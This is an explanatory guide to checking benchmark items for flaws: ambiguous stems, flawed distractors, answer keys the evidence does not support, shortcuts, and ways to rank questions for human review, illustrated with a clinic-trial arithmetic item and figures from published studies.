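In the vote, annotators judged whether the writing was clear, for about a cent per rating. In the later stage, at least two annotators answered each question and were told to spend five minutes or more on it. A voter can strongly agree that a question about Meta's operating income is clearly written without noticing that it has two answers. Raising the threshold doesn't help if none of the voters noticed the second reading.

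Lowering the threshold creates another problem, because four reviewers who missed a second reading of the question can then outvote the one who found it. A reading can be valid when only one reviewer notices it, so a single specific objection deserves a check even if the question passes the vote.

The later annotators may have missed some cases too. They could see the original answer and four models' answers, and the guidelines only advised them to try the question first.

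Before the vote, the team had also removed questions with vague terms such as "some", "often" and "roughly". A word list like this helps reviewers notice possible problems but is a poor test of ambiguity. It includes "many", so a literal search would flag the clinic question for "How many", which is clear, and miss the ambiguous phrases "in the trial" and "in the summer".

### Rereading the answers marked wrong

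Model answers marked wrong can reveal valid alternatives that reviewers missed. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) created Dutch word puzzles whose three clues each describe a different sense of the answer. The answer to one is *advocaat*, which is a lawyer, a drink similar to eggnog and the surname of a football coach. The puzzles have no answer options, so any Dutch word could turn out to be a second answer. The curators carefully checked that no obvious alternative remained.

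The researchers then reread every answer that the scoring program had marked wrong for three models and one person. Four puzzles had a second correct answer. In one, the answer had to be a word for a caregiver, a member of a religious order and a family member. The answer key gave *zuster* (sister), but *broeder* (brother) fits just as well. In another, the clue "a term in sport" was too vague to exclude the alternative *vak*.

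Van Noord and Voors realised that checking only a few models' answers was unfair, because an unchecked system could lose marks for an equally good alternative. The 18,866 different wrong answers across all the experiments were too many to read, so the researchers reviewed the 532 unchecked ones that had occurred at least six times. They accepted three more (two plurals and a verb form of the intended words), then added all seven alternatives to the key and rescored every system.

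The scores changed little overall, but the alternatives mattered more for the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, where they made up 3 of the 28 answers first marked wrong. They made up none of the 188 from Fietje 2, a small Dutch model. Rarer alternatives may have been missed, since nobody read most of the answers that occurred fewer than six times.

The same study shows that a question people fail is not necessarily ambiguous. Each of the 200 test puzzles had three human attempts, and all three failed on 43 puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an accepted answer to 72.5% of those 43, averaged over different orders of the clues. The clues could therefore lead to an accepted answer in most of these puzzles, but matching the answer key does not rule out a second valid answer.

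Builders can also read models' answers before releasing a benchmark. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), the question writers saw five models' replies, which led many of them to revise their questions and sometimes their answers. All the contributors could later see one another's questions and the models' replies, and their discussions led to corrections of some major errors. A model's reply is useful here because it may be a second correct answer, but a person still has to check it against the question.

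## Checking the wrong options

Flawed distractors, the options meant to be wrong, can distort scores in either direction. If a distractor is also correct, a model that chooses it is marked wrong, and that failure is not the model's own. A model can rule out a distractor without knowing the answer if it is implausible or its wording differs noticeably from the correct answer's, and this hides the model's own failures.

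### Why fixing one fault can cause the other

Distractors become more tempting as they get closer to the truth, so a writer who strengthens a weak one may create a second right answer. Fixing this can give the key away. For example, the writer may add "always" to make the distractor false, but experienced test-takers know that options with "always" are usually wrong. Or the writer may qualify the key until no other option is defensible, which makes the key the longest option.

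Both faults can also become more common at once. MMLU is a widely used set of exam questions on many subjects, and its successor, MMLU-Pro, added distractors written by a language model to make the test harder. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions. Ten models averaged 79% accuracy on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. Automated judges flagged implausible distractors in 17% of MMLU-Pro questions, up from 7% in MMLU, and a second correct option in 22%, up from 10%. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but one of the new distractors, "does not change", means the same thing.

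Cleaning the benchmark HellaSwag to produce GoldenSwag reduced the share of questions with several correct options from 18% to 4%, but raised the share with grammatical mismatches between stem and options from 68% to 79%. A reviewer therefore has to repeat the whole check after any change to the options.

### Checking each distractor

Once the reviewer has answered the question without seeing the key, the check of the distractors has five steps:

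1. Argue for each distractor as if it were the key.
2. State the fact that rules it out.
3. Name the mistake that should lead a test-taker to choose it.
4. Compare the options' length, grammar and level of detail.
5. Hide the stem and try to pick the key from the options alone.

Reviewers who know the intended answer can easily assume that the other options are wrong. Arguing for one of those options makes them look for a reading on which it is right. To rule it out, they should cite a fact from the evidence or from settled knowledge. If they can say only that the intended answer sounds better, the other option may also be right.

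Naming the mistake behind each wrong option helps reviewers find weak distractors, because an option with no plausible mistake behind it is filler. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026) describes a benchmark on indirect and playful Chinese online comments, for which seven annotators reviewed 6,400 questions drafted by a model. They checked that each distractor was a plausible misreading of the comment and that one answer was best. They rejected questions with weak distractors or several defensible options, but rewrote questions based on a useful misunderstanding that the model had worded badly.

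Reviewers can record their verdict on each distractor using the five codes from *Beyond BLEU*: wrong but plausible, also correct, a synonym of the correct answer, the wrong kind of thing, or the right kind but too implausible. Only distractors that are wrong but plausible should stay as they are.

Comparing the options' form matters because models can exploit differences unrelated to the question. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, advise builders to produce all the options the same way, with the same writer or model and the same source. They also recommend pairs of questions that share their options but have different correct answers, so that a model that ignores the question can't get both right. For instance, with the options "the sun" and "rain", one question asks what some aerosols block when they lower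 temperatures, and the other asks which increases moisture.

Success with the stem hidden does not always indicate a fault in the question. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues give the example of a question about what belongs in a recycling bin, with the options used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model might choose the can because soda is the only drink, which is a shortcut. It might instead work out that the question is probably about recycling and answer it as intended. The researchers therefore asked models to guess the missing question too, and counted a shortcut only if the models chose the key but guessed the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the apparent rate of shortcuts from 83% to 6%. A human reviewer can do the same by writing down the guessed question and the reason for the choice.

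The clinic item shows how much a distractor depends on its stem. With the faulty stem, "How many patients were in the trial in the summer?", 50 is unfair because nothing in the passage rules it out. With the repaired stem, which asks how many were still in the trial at the end of August, the sentence "Twelve left before May" rules out 50. The option is now fair, because it catches a specific mistake, forgetting to subtract the people who left. Similarly, 28 catches people who overlook the June arrivals, and 40 catches those who stop after the first sentence. (The gap in the passage about later departures remains.)

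A test-taker who sees the clinic passage but not the stem might still choose 38, because it is the only option that uses all three numbers. The test-taker is using a shortcut if they choose 38 just because it looks like the result of a longer sum, but not if they have also guessed that the question asks how many patients remained.

### When a hard distractor becomes a second right answer

Even careful reviewers can disagree about whether a distractor is merely tempting or also correct. In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 8,090 questions on UK government public health guidance. They had a language model write each question with a key and six distractors. They asked it for wrong options that were "very plausible and challenging even for a public health expert", but also warned it against including correct answers.

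Human experts then reviewed a random sample of 800 questions. Pairs of experts reviewed the first 150, and the whole group discussed every discrepancy and agreed on a verdict. This let them correct inconsistencies in how they applied the criteria. Experts from that round then reviewed the other 650 alone. The experts judged about 5.5% of the questions invalid, mostly because a distractor was as good an answer as the key.

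Harris and colleagues call the line between a challenging distractor and an equally valid answer "subjective". Questions about guidance often ask for the best answer, and several options may be sensible advice, so reviewers have to decide how much better the marked answer needs to be. In an earlier sample of 150 questions, from a version of the benchmark with many more errors, two experts classified 81% of the questions the same way, with a kappa of only 0.39. The team estimates that 4.1% to 7.3% of questions are invalid, but this range accounts only for sampling error. Stricter or more lenient reviewers could produce a figure outside it.

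The 5.5% also leaves out most weak distractors. The review protocol rated a question "acceptable" even if its wrong options were trivially wrong and the correct answer was easy to guess. It was much stricter about distractors that were also correct.

Of the 760 reviewed questions used for scoring, 718 were valid and 42 were invalid. GPT-4.5 matched the key on 94.2% of the valid questions and 71.4% of the invalid ones, which amounts to 42 failures on valid questions and 12 on invalid ones. The invalid questions made up 5.5% of the set but accounted for 22% of the model's failures.

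### Statistics from educational testing

If many people or models have already taken a test, their choices can help reviewers find faulty distractors (wrong options). *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* (Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed, 2009) examined 514 questions from nursing tests at a Hong Kong university. It counted a distractor as functioning if at least 5% of test-takers chose it and it was less popular among the top-scoring 27% than among the bottom-scoring 27%. Of the 1,542 distractors, only 52.2% functioned, and 10.2% were never chosen. Just 13.8% of the questions had three functioning distractors, and the researchers concluded that one correct answer and two good distractors would be enough in most cases.

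Another way to measure whom an option attracts is the correlation between choosing it and the total score:

$$r = \frac{M_1 - M}{s}\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Here $M_1$ is the average score of those who chose the option, $M$ is the average score of all test-takers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $p$ is the share who chose the option. The correlation should be positive for the key and negative for a distractor.

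Suppose ten test-takers answer the clinic item with its faulty stem, and their scores on the rest of the test are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, one each. The average is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 2.87.

| Option | Scores of those who chose it | Average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2 | 2.00 | −0.41 |
| 38 (key) | 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5.75 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 1, 3 | 2.00 | −0.61 |
| 50 | 7, 9, 10 | 8.67 | 0.72 |

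For 50, the formula gives (8.67 − 5.5) / 2.87 × √(0.3 / 0.7) = 0.72. The strongest test-takers prefer this distractor to the key, which suggests that the distractor is also correct or that the key is wrong. The correlations for 28 and 40 are negative, as expected for fair distractors. Ten test-takers are far too few for a real analysis. Even a large positive correlation is only a reason to reread the question, because strong test-takers can share a misconception.

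The correlation can also mislead when a question is very hard. If few test-takers find the key and many choose crude distractors, those who choose a subtle distractor may score above average even though that option is plainly wrong. Pan and Jiang (2022), in *Examining distractor qualities of pediatrics subject tests from a national assessment*, therefore also used a version that compares people who chose the distractor with only those who chose the key. In the clinic example, those who chose 50 still have the higher average, 8.67 against 5.75 for those who chose the key.

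The 5% threshold has the opposite weakness, because it penalizes easy questions. If 90% of test-takers choose the key, at most two of four distractors can reach 5%. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* reports that 68.3% of the 2,948 distractors studied were each chosen by fewer than 5% of candidates, and that easier questions had more such distractors. Pan and Jiang tried a threshold equal to a tenth of the share of test-takers who answer wrongly, so it falls as a question gets easier. It is 1% for a question that 90% get right and 6% for one that 40% get right.

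Strong models answer many benchmark questions correctly. A wrong option that no current model chooses may be implausible, or it may represent a mistake that these models no longer make. Reviewers still need to read it to tell which.

### How common the faults are, and what they do to scores

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues ran a wider audit, using language models to check questions against 19 writing rules from education. The rules cover distractors, clarity and format, and the audit also looked for shortcuts and for copies of the questions online. The team tested the automated judges against 8,042 human judgments, 4,123 of them existing labels on questions written for students. They then applied the judges to up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks.

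In seven of the benchmarks, more than 90% of the questions broke at least two rules. The judges flagged implausible distractors in 56% of the questions from benchmarks not based on student exams, compared with 11% of the questions from exam-based benchmarks. But not every broken rule is a defect. One rule requires numerical options to be in order, and breaking it doesn't change which answer is correct.

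Ten models averaged 75% on questions that broke two or more rules and 83% on the others. The writing errors may not explain the whole gap, because flawed questions may also differ from the rest in subject or difficulty. When the researchers removed the flawed questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first in the ranking, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing random questions instead changed the order less, and removing only the questions with shortcuts left it unchanged.

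A simple count of broken rules combines two kinds of flaw. Some give cues that should make a question easier, such as a correct option that is longer than the wrong ones. Others confuse people and should make it harder, such as ambiguous wording or negatives in the question text. In *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design*, Moore (2026) separated the two kinds in 1,230 questions from medical licensing exams, school mathematics and a university database course. People took 14–29% longer to answer questions with confusing flaws, depending on the subject. Moore expected cues to speed people up, but found no significant effect on response time.

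Cues could still be harmful, since they could help people choose the key without saving them any time. Moore's automated detector may also have flagged cues that people could not use. The study provides little evidence about the two main distractor faults, because the detector found no questions with more than one correct answer and almost none with implausible distractors. Moore put both faults in a third group, structural flaws, whose effect was hard to predict.

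Some other evidence suggests that length cues matter little to students. *Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education* (2026) analysed 691 questions and found almost no correlation (−0.066) between the difference in length between the key and the other options and how well a question separated stronger students from weaker ones.

Models can be more sensitive than human reviewers to differences between the correct and wrong options. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2026) studied HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible ending for a short text. The correct endings came from existing texts, while an early GPT model wrote the wrong ones. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 72% when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when it was not.

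The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash review all 10,042 questions in the validation set, and compared a sample of its judgments with those of human annotators. Gemini flagged implausible distractors in 85.1% of the questions, including one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". It also found more than one correct option in 8.0%, whereas the judges in the study by Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues found this in 18% of a sample of the same questions. The difference further suggests that reviewers disagree about whether an option is a good distractor or a second right answer.

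Chizhov and colleagues then removed the text that the endings were supposed to continue. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. That figure includes wrong choices, so accuracy is a more direct measure of how many questions models can answer without the text. Qwen 2.5 32B, when shown all the options together, chose the right ending for about 92% of the questions with the text and 70% without it. Random guessing would give 25%.

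HellaSwag had human validators review its questions after automated filtering, and people answered about 95% correctly. But this score can't rule out weak distractors, because people would also do well if they just avoided the endings that made no sense.

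## Checking that the evidence supports the answer

An item can have a clear stem and fair distractors and still have a key that doesn't follow from the evidence. Reviewers often check for this by asking only whether the evidence supports the answer. That merges four narrower questions:

- Sufficiency: is the evidence enough to establish the key?
- Necessity: does the answer depend on every piece of it?
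- Contradiction: does anything else in the source contradict the key or support another answer?
- Evidence-free answering: can a test-taker find the key without the evidence?

Each question needs its own test, and the faults push scores in different directions.

| Fault | Test | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence does not establish the key | Answer from the evidence alone | Lowers them |
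| Some of the evidence is unnecessary | Remove one piece at a time | Raises them if the item becomes easier than intended |
| Other material contradicts the key or supports another answer | Search the full source | Lowers them |
| The item gives its answer away | Answer without the evidence | Raises them |

When the evidence is insufficient to support the answer, the benchmark marks a careful model wrong and gives credit to a model that happens to share the question writer's unstated assumption.

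### Answering from the evidence alone

To test whether the evidence is sufficient, a reviewer who hasn't seen the answer key tries to answer the question using only the cited evidence. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *ELAIPBench* for 403 multiple-choice questions about AI research papers. The writer of each question supplied word-for-word excerpts from the paper, and a verifier tried to answer from them. Both earned a bonus only if the verifier was right, so writers had a reason to supply complete evidence. Even so, 38% of the questions failed at first, and the writers had to improve the excerpts or the question. All the writers had published AI research and chose papers they knew well, and people who know a source well can easily overlook what an excerpt leaves out.

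Reviewers also have to set aside what they already know. One question has an option that may well be true, but the paper doesn't support it, so it is wrong according to the key. An expert who answers from general knowledge could choose it. Marking that answer wrong is fair only if the instructions tell test-takers to answer from the paper.

When an answer depends on several facts, it helps to check them one by one and then together. For *RIVO* (2026), a study of AI research agents, a language model split each question into clues and picked out text that seemed to support each one. Human annotators reviewed the model's choices and confirmed that explicit text justified every clue. They then judged whether the clues together were enough to answer the question, because the clues can all be true and still not settle the answer. If five rounds of searching didn't turn up enough evidence, they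 removed the question.

Checking the evidence can remove a large share of machine-written questions. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark on very long documents, had experts answer each drafted question again and mark the pages and quotes that support the answer. Of 3,550 drafts, 2,104 (59.3%) passed, though some of the others may have failed because they were ambiguous rather than because they lacked support.

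Cui, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling the Past to Answer the Present*, combined several of these precautions. Their 4,983 questions are asked partway through a video and depend on earlier footage. For example, as someone picks up a knife to cut vegetables, the question might be what the knife touched before. A model first tried to answer each question from the selected clips alone, and the question went to human reviewers only if the model's answer matched the generated answer key. The reviewers derived their own answer from the source video before looking at the key. A second reviewer checked the question without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

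The reviewers also checked that each clip was necessary and that the clips together were sufficient. Each clip had to contribute to the answer, and together they had to contain every fact required and let a viewer answer without the rest of the video.

A less demanding method is to show reviewers the answer and ask whether it follows from the evidence. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used this method to check a benchmark of 2,100 questions about first-person videos more than an hour long. The benchmark tests whether a system can find the one short clip that contains the answer. For a random sample of 577 questions, two annotators each saw the clip, the question and the reference answer, and judged whether the answer could reasonably be inferred.

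Both annotators said yes for 96.9% of the sample, so at least one objected to about 18 questions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.63, which implies that both objected to only about half of those 18. The 96.9% may be too high, because the annotators had already seen the answer.

Models can help with this test, but their failures on it are hard to interpret. *EGOMEMREASON* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 questions about week-long recordings from wearable cameras. Gemini-3-Flash answered 39.6% correctly from the whole recording and 67.2% when it received only the clips with the evidence. It may have missed the rest because the clips were insufficient or because the questions were too hard for it, and a person has to check the clips to find out which.

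### Removing one piece at a time

To test whether each piece of evidence is necessary, the reviewer removes one piece at a time and checks whether the answer still follows. This matters most when a benchmark is supposed to test whether models can combine information. *Video-DCI* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 400 questions that each require evidence from at least two videos in a collection on one topic. One example concerns how a backstage adjustment changed the way an outfit moved in a Dior fashion show. One clip shows the outfit moving stiffly, another shows someone repositioning its support, and a third shows it moving freely on the runway. Without the backstage clip, a viewer can see that the movement changed but not why.

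For each question, a second annotator confirmed that removing any required fact left part of the answer unsupported. The annotator then searched the whole collection for a single video, or a smaller set of clips, that would be enough to support the answer. If one video was enough, the team revised or removed the question.

An unnecessary clip may make the question easier than its designers intended, even though it doesn't make the key wrong. A high score is then weaker evidence that a model can combine information. The same is true if the source contains two separate sets of evidence for the same answer. A model that finds either set can answer correctly, and a grader that checks only the answer will mark it right.

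If the benchmark also scores the evidence that models cite, a model could lose marks for citing good clips that the annotators hadn't listed. Cui and colleagues avoid this by removing questions with more than one separate set of sufficient clips. In their benchmark of financial questions, Agrawal and colleagues keep such questions but interpret the citation scores cautiously. Experts listed indicators that are sufficient to answer each question, but the researchers don't treat the list as mandatory, because an answer based on other defensible indicators can still be right. This approach seems better where experts often reach the same conclusion from different data.

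### Searching the full source

Reviewers who see only the selected evidence can't notice that something elsewhere contradicts it. Wang and colleagues therefore used two tiers of review for their questions about week-long recordings. In the first tier, six annotators spent about 20 minutes on each question. They watched the footage from the moment the question arises and the clips the software had selected as evidence, and they could browse a list of related clips.

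In the second tier, members of the research team reviewed the participant's full multi-day recording. They answered each question again without looking at the key and investigated every mismatch. The wider view exposed four kinds of fault that reviewers can't see in the selected clips:

- Footage that the software had not selected supported another valid answer.
- A distractor was true at some other point in the recording.
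- The answer became clear only after the moment when the question arises, in footage that the model is not allowed to see.
- The same object, place or activity recurred on several days, so the question could refer to more than one occasion.

Suppose a question asks which food someone has eaten at a particular table, with "noodles" as a distractor. The selected clips show only rice. If the person ate noodles there two days earlier, the distractor is also correct, and a model that remembers this and answers "noodles" is marked wrong.

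Human review rejected 41.8% of the candidate questions and left 11.0% unchanged. Reviewers substantially revised the machine-written answers or options in 70.4% of the questions they kept. These figures from Wang and colleagues cover human review as a whole, so they don't show how many faults only the second tier caught.

Lee and colleagues measured how often a question could be answered from footage outside its labelled evidence. They divided the videos for their 300 test questions into 2,094 two-minute windows. Two annotators watched all of the windows and judged, for 10,206 pairs of a window and a question, whether the window alone was enough to answer the question. Both annotators judged it insufficient in 97.1% of the pairs where the window was outside the labelled evidence.

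The 97.1% is a share of question-window pairs, not the share of questions with only one source of evidence. There were about 34 windows per question, so the other 2.9% of pairs average roughly one extra window per question that at least one annotator considered sufficient. Those windows could be concentrated in a few questions or spread across most of them.

The result also combines two situations that affect scores differently. In the first, another window supports the same answer as the key. For instance, the team's automated filters had removed a question about the colour of a man's watch because other footage also showed that it was black. Such a question is a poor test of whether a system found the right clip, but its key is correct. In the second, another window supports a different answer, so the item is defective and a right answer can be marked wrong.

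*DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, uses a scheme that helps distinguish such cases. Its reviewers inspected a sample of items for pages that the evidence annotations had missed, and sorted those pages into four groups: required evidence, duplicates, related pages that don't support the answer, and pages that a model wrongly treated as evidence. They found required evidence missing in 2.67% of the sample. Reviewers also looking for contradictions should add a group for pages that support a different answer.

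Without such a search, reviewers can mistake a question whose answer is contradicted elsewhere in the paper for a hard one. After checking the excerpts, Dai and colleagues gave each question to another annotator, who had the whole paper but not the excerpts. They classed the question as hard if this annotator answered incorrectly, as happened with 209 of the 403 questions. Some of these may really be hard, but for others the annotator may have found a passage in the paper that supports a different answer.

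The models' results are another reason to check these questions. No model scored above 1% on the 209 questions, which is lower than random guessing should achieve. Very effective distractors or wrong answer keys could explain this. Someone would have to compare the excerpts with the rest of each paper to tell which.

### Answering without the evidence

The last test is to hide the evidence and see whether models can still answer the question. On *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a video benchmark about dementia care, the four highest scores without the video were between 82% and 85%. Giving those four models the video changed their scores by at most 1.8 points, and none improved by more than 0.3.

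These averages hide large differences between question types. Without the video, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 94% on questions about a person's attributes, because the question named the attribute. On two-option questions about whether a caregiver had responded appropriately, it scored 50%, the level expected from guessing. The caregiver questions depend on the video, so reviewers should check each question type separately before discarding a whole benchmark.

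Other benchmarks have this problem too. *Video-Index* (2026) had two models answer from the question and options alone, without the video, and compared the better model's accuracy with a reference accuracy for each benchmark. The better model beat the reference on 4 of the 98 benchmarks whose options did not give the answers away by themselves.

Automated filters often remove every question that a model answers correctly without the evidence, but some of those answers are lucky guesses. Yang and colleagues treat a correct answer only as a warning. They test each item with the question alone and then with other limited inputs, such as video titles, speech transcripts, thumbnails and the most informative single frame. They revise or remove the item only if a person can point to the information that reveals the answer.

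Some questions can be answered from their wording alone. One question that Lee and colleagues filtered out describes someone standing beside a carton of milk and asks for the colour of the liquid in a measuring cup. The mention of milk gives away the answer, white, so a model that gets this right may not have understood the video.

A model's low score without the evidence is reassuring, but reviewers should check whether that model helped filter the questions. On the questions about week-long recordings, Qwen-3-VL-32B scored 18.8% and Gemini-3-Flash 20.4% without video, close to the 16.8% expected from guessing. The filter had removed questions that at least two of three models, including Qwen, could answer without video, which partly explains Qwen's low score. Gemini-3-Flash's score is better evidence that the questions require the video because it was not one of the three, although a related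 Gemini model was.

### When a plausible answer lacks support

A question can seem answerable because people and models readily give sensible answers to it, so reviewers need to check separately whether the evidence supports the reference answer. Agrawal and colleagues started with 450 candidate questions and removed 47 because the necessary company or historical data were missing or the question was redundant. A financial expert then reviewed the other 403, recording separately whether the reference answer was correct and whether the evidence fully supported it.

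The expert judged 401 answers correct but only 399 fully supported, so at least two correct answers lacked full support. The researchers accepted 400 questions for the final set, at least one of which must therefore lack full support. These high pass rates apply only to questions that had already passed the check for missing data, not to the broader collection of 1,400.

When the evidence provided with a question doesn't support the answer, an expert or a model might still answer correctly from general knowledge. But a model that relies only on the evidence may reasonably decline to answer and lose the mark. Coding benchmarks have a similar fault when hidden tests check for something the task description doesn't mention.

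A model's confident answer does not show that the evidence supports it. One question is whether NVIDIA's "pullback" in July 2025 was a buying opportunity. The share price did not pull back that month, yet three of four leading models accepted the premise and recommended buying. Reviewers who relied on the models' answers to judge whether the question made sense would have missed the false premise.

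The researchers checked numbers in draft answers against the financial data and labelled them supported, contradicted or not found. Reviewers can use the same labels for each claim behind a key. If a claim is contradicted, the key is probably wrong. If a claim is not found, the key may be right, but the item needs more evidence before a model can fairly be expected to reach that answer.

### Completing the clinic item

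The clinic item now has a clear stem and fair distractors, but its passage still says nothing about departures from May onward. One more sentence closes the gap:

> A clinic enrolled 40 patients in March. Twelve left before May. Ten more joined in June. Nobody else joined or left before September.
>
> How many patients were still in the trial at the end of August?
>
> 28, 38, 40 or 50

The answer is now 40 − 12 + 10 = 38. The new sentence rules out later departures, including any among the ten who joined in June. It also rules out patients who had joined before March, which the original passage did not. "Before September" includes all of August, so the evidence covers the date in the question.

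Every sentence is necessary. Without the first, there is no starting number. Without the second, the passage supports an answer of 50, and without the third, it supports 28. Without the fourth, the number at the end of August is unknown.

The passage is the entire source, so a reviewer has nothing else to check for contradictions. If it were an extract from a longer trial report, the reviewer would have to check the rest, since a table of withdrawals might list three patients who left in July. Without the passage, the question gives no good reason to prefer 38 to the other numbers.

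## Choosing which questions to review first

Reviewers spent about 20 minutes on each of the questions about week-long recordings. At that pace, one person would need more than 330 hours to review 1,000 questions. Teams that don't have that much time have to choose which questions to review.

### Full, random and ranked review

A team can review every item, a random sample, or the items most likely to be defective. Full review finds the most defects, though reviewers still miss some. A random sample finds few, but it is representative, so the team can use it to estimate how many defects are in the rest. Reviewing the items most likely to be defective finds more defects than a random sample for the same effort, but the team can't use the results to make that estimate.

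Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, the team can review 200 of them, and reviewers catch 80% of the defects in the items they read. The team uses a warning sign, such as models disagreeing with the answer key, to sort the items into three groups, or strata, with different defect rates. The table gives the expected number of defects found.

| Stratum | Items | Defect rate | Defects | Random: reviews | Random: found | Ranked: reviews | Ranked: found |
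|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 30% | 30 | 20 | 4.8 | 100 | 24.0 |
| Middle | 300 | 8% | 24 | 60 | 3.8 | 100 | 6.4 |
| Low risk | 600 | 1% | 6 | 120 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 6% | 60 | 200 | 9.6 | 200 | 30.4 |

Ranked review finds about 30 defects and random review about 10. Full review would find 48 but take five times the work. Ranking does better than random review only because the warning sign is associated with defects. Without that association, all three strata would have a defect rate of 6%, and ranked review would also find about 10.

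### What one review is worth

The chance of a defect is only one of the things that make a review worthwhile. The value of a review can be written as

$$V = \frac{p \times s \times e}{t}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the item is defective, $s$ is the chance that the reviewer finds the defect if there is one, $e$ is the defect's effect on the conclusion, and $t$ is the time the review takes.

The ranking in the table assumes that $s$, $e$ and $t$ are the same for every item. A difference in time alone can reverse the order. If high-risk items take 20 minutes each and middle items take 4, reviewers find 0.3 × 0.8 / 20 = 0.012 defects per minute on high-risk items and 0.08 × 0.8 / 4 = 0.016 on middle items. With 2,000 minutes, a team that starts with the high-risk items reviews all 100 and finds 24 defects. A team that starts with the middle items reviews all 300 and 40 high-risk ones, and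 finds about 29.

The chance of finding a defect depends on what the reviewer can see. Reviewing only selected clips from a long video is of little use if the suspected fault is a contradiction elsewhere in the video, however suspicious the question looks.

Which questions to review first depends on the claim the benchmark is meant to support. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions. All twelve missed the same 107, and the four leading models disagreed on another 445. If the claim is about which model is best, the 445 matter much more for close comparisons. Removing any of the 107 can't change the ranking, because no model scored a point on them. Correcting a wrong answer key could change it, because only the models that gave the right answer would gain. If the claim is about how far models fall short of a perfect score, the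 107 matter a great deal, because they cap every score at about 96.5%.

Before reviewing anything, a team can roughly estimate how much suspect items affect a result by recalculating it without them. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) did this in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* for a study of language models whose reasoning had been cut short. A separate, cheaper model that chose an answer from the unfinished reasoning was 4.1 points more accurate than the original models when they were forced to answer. The gap was 4.4 points without the 140 items flagged for disagreement with the labels or for manual review. Reviewing those items is therefore unlikely to overturn the comparison, although defects among the unflagged items could still affect it.

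Reviewers can also choose what to check first by how much it could affect the results. Van Noord and Voors checked the more frequent wrong answers to their puzzles, since accepting a rare one barely changes the scores. *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) applies a similar rule to a collection of battery data. Reviewers almost always check a battery's chemistry and capacity, while the software accepts more of the minor descriptive details automatically.

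### How risk scores and flag counts misspend effort

Two review queues can contain the same number of faults and still lead to very different results. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 720 answers of the kind an AI assistant might give about financial tables and scientific claims. Half of the answers were deliberately wrong, and the budget covered 144 reviews. One queue ranked answers by the estimated risk of an error. The other multiplied that risk by how easy the error would be to repair and how serious it was, then divided by the cost of the review.

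The two queues contained about 142 and 144 wrong answers, close to the maximum possible. But reviewers could repair only about 43 of those in the risk queue from the available evidence, compared with about 102 in the other. When questions were ranked by risk, much of the review budget went to errors that reviewers could do little about.

Despite this gain, the second queue left out every answer that overstated the scope of a claim, because such errors are hard to repair. It also left more error in place than the risk queue when the researchers weighted errors by seriousness. They had set the ease of repair and seriousness of each type of error themselves, so the size of the gain depends on those choices.

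Benchmark builders can discard an item they can't repair, so ease of repair matters less to them than to someone correcting an assistant's answers. The formula above therefore uses the reviewer's chance of finding the defect instead of the ease of repairing it.

Ranking items by how many flags an automated checker gives them can be worse than ranking them by risk. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* examines a checker that was right 94.13% of the time about whether an item broke a particular writing rule. Human reviewers had found only 356 violations in 5,149 decisions, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right 93.09% of the time.

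Ranking items by their number of flags also gives every violation equal weight, so an item with three stylistic faults would be reviewed before one with a second right answer.

Checkers may also be worst at finding the faults that matter most. In a study of dental questions that the same review describes, GPT-4 found 12 of the 44 flaws that experts had identified. It found all seven duplicates but only one of the six incorrect or missing answers. Reviewers who started with the questions it flagged would see the duplicates before most of the questions with incorrect or missing answers.

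### Models that disagree with the key

Once several models have answered a benchmark's questions, reviewers can use those answers to find questions that may be faulty, with little extra work. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested how well this works in a preprint of December 1, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

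On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, and it differed from the answer key. Human review resolved 63 of these 69 cases and found the key wrong in every one. The models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two, one question had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third option for the other.

This is very strong evidence for reviewing such questions first, but not for reviewing only those questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes MMLU-Redux, an earlier manual check of part of the benchmark, which had already corrected 85 of the keys in the comparison. In only 34 of those cases did all 12 models agree on an answer that differed from the original key, so a team that relied on unanimous disagreement would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

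A less demanding rule for flagging questions does not necessarily find more flawed ones. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* describes a study that flagged a clinical pharmacology question when two models gave the same answer and it differed from the answer key. The rule found 35.3% of the flawed questions, and 54.6% of the questions it flagged were flawed.

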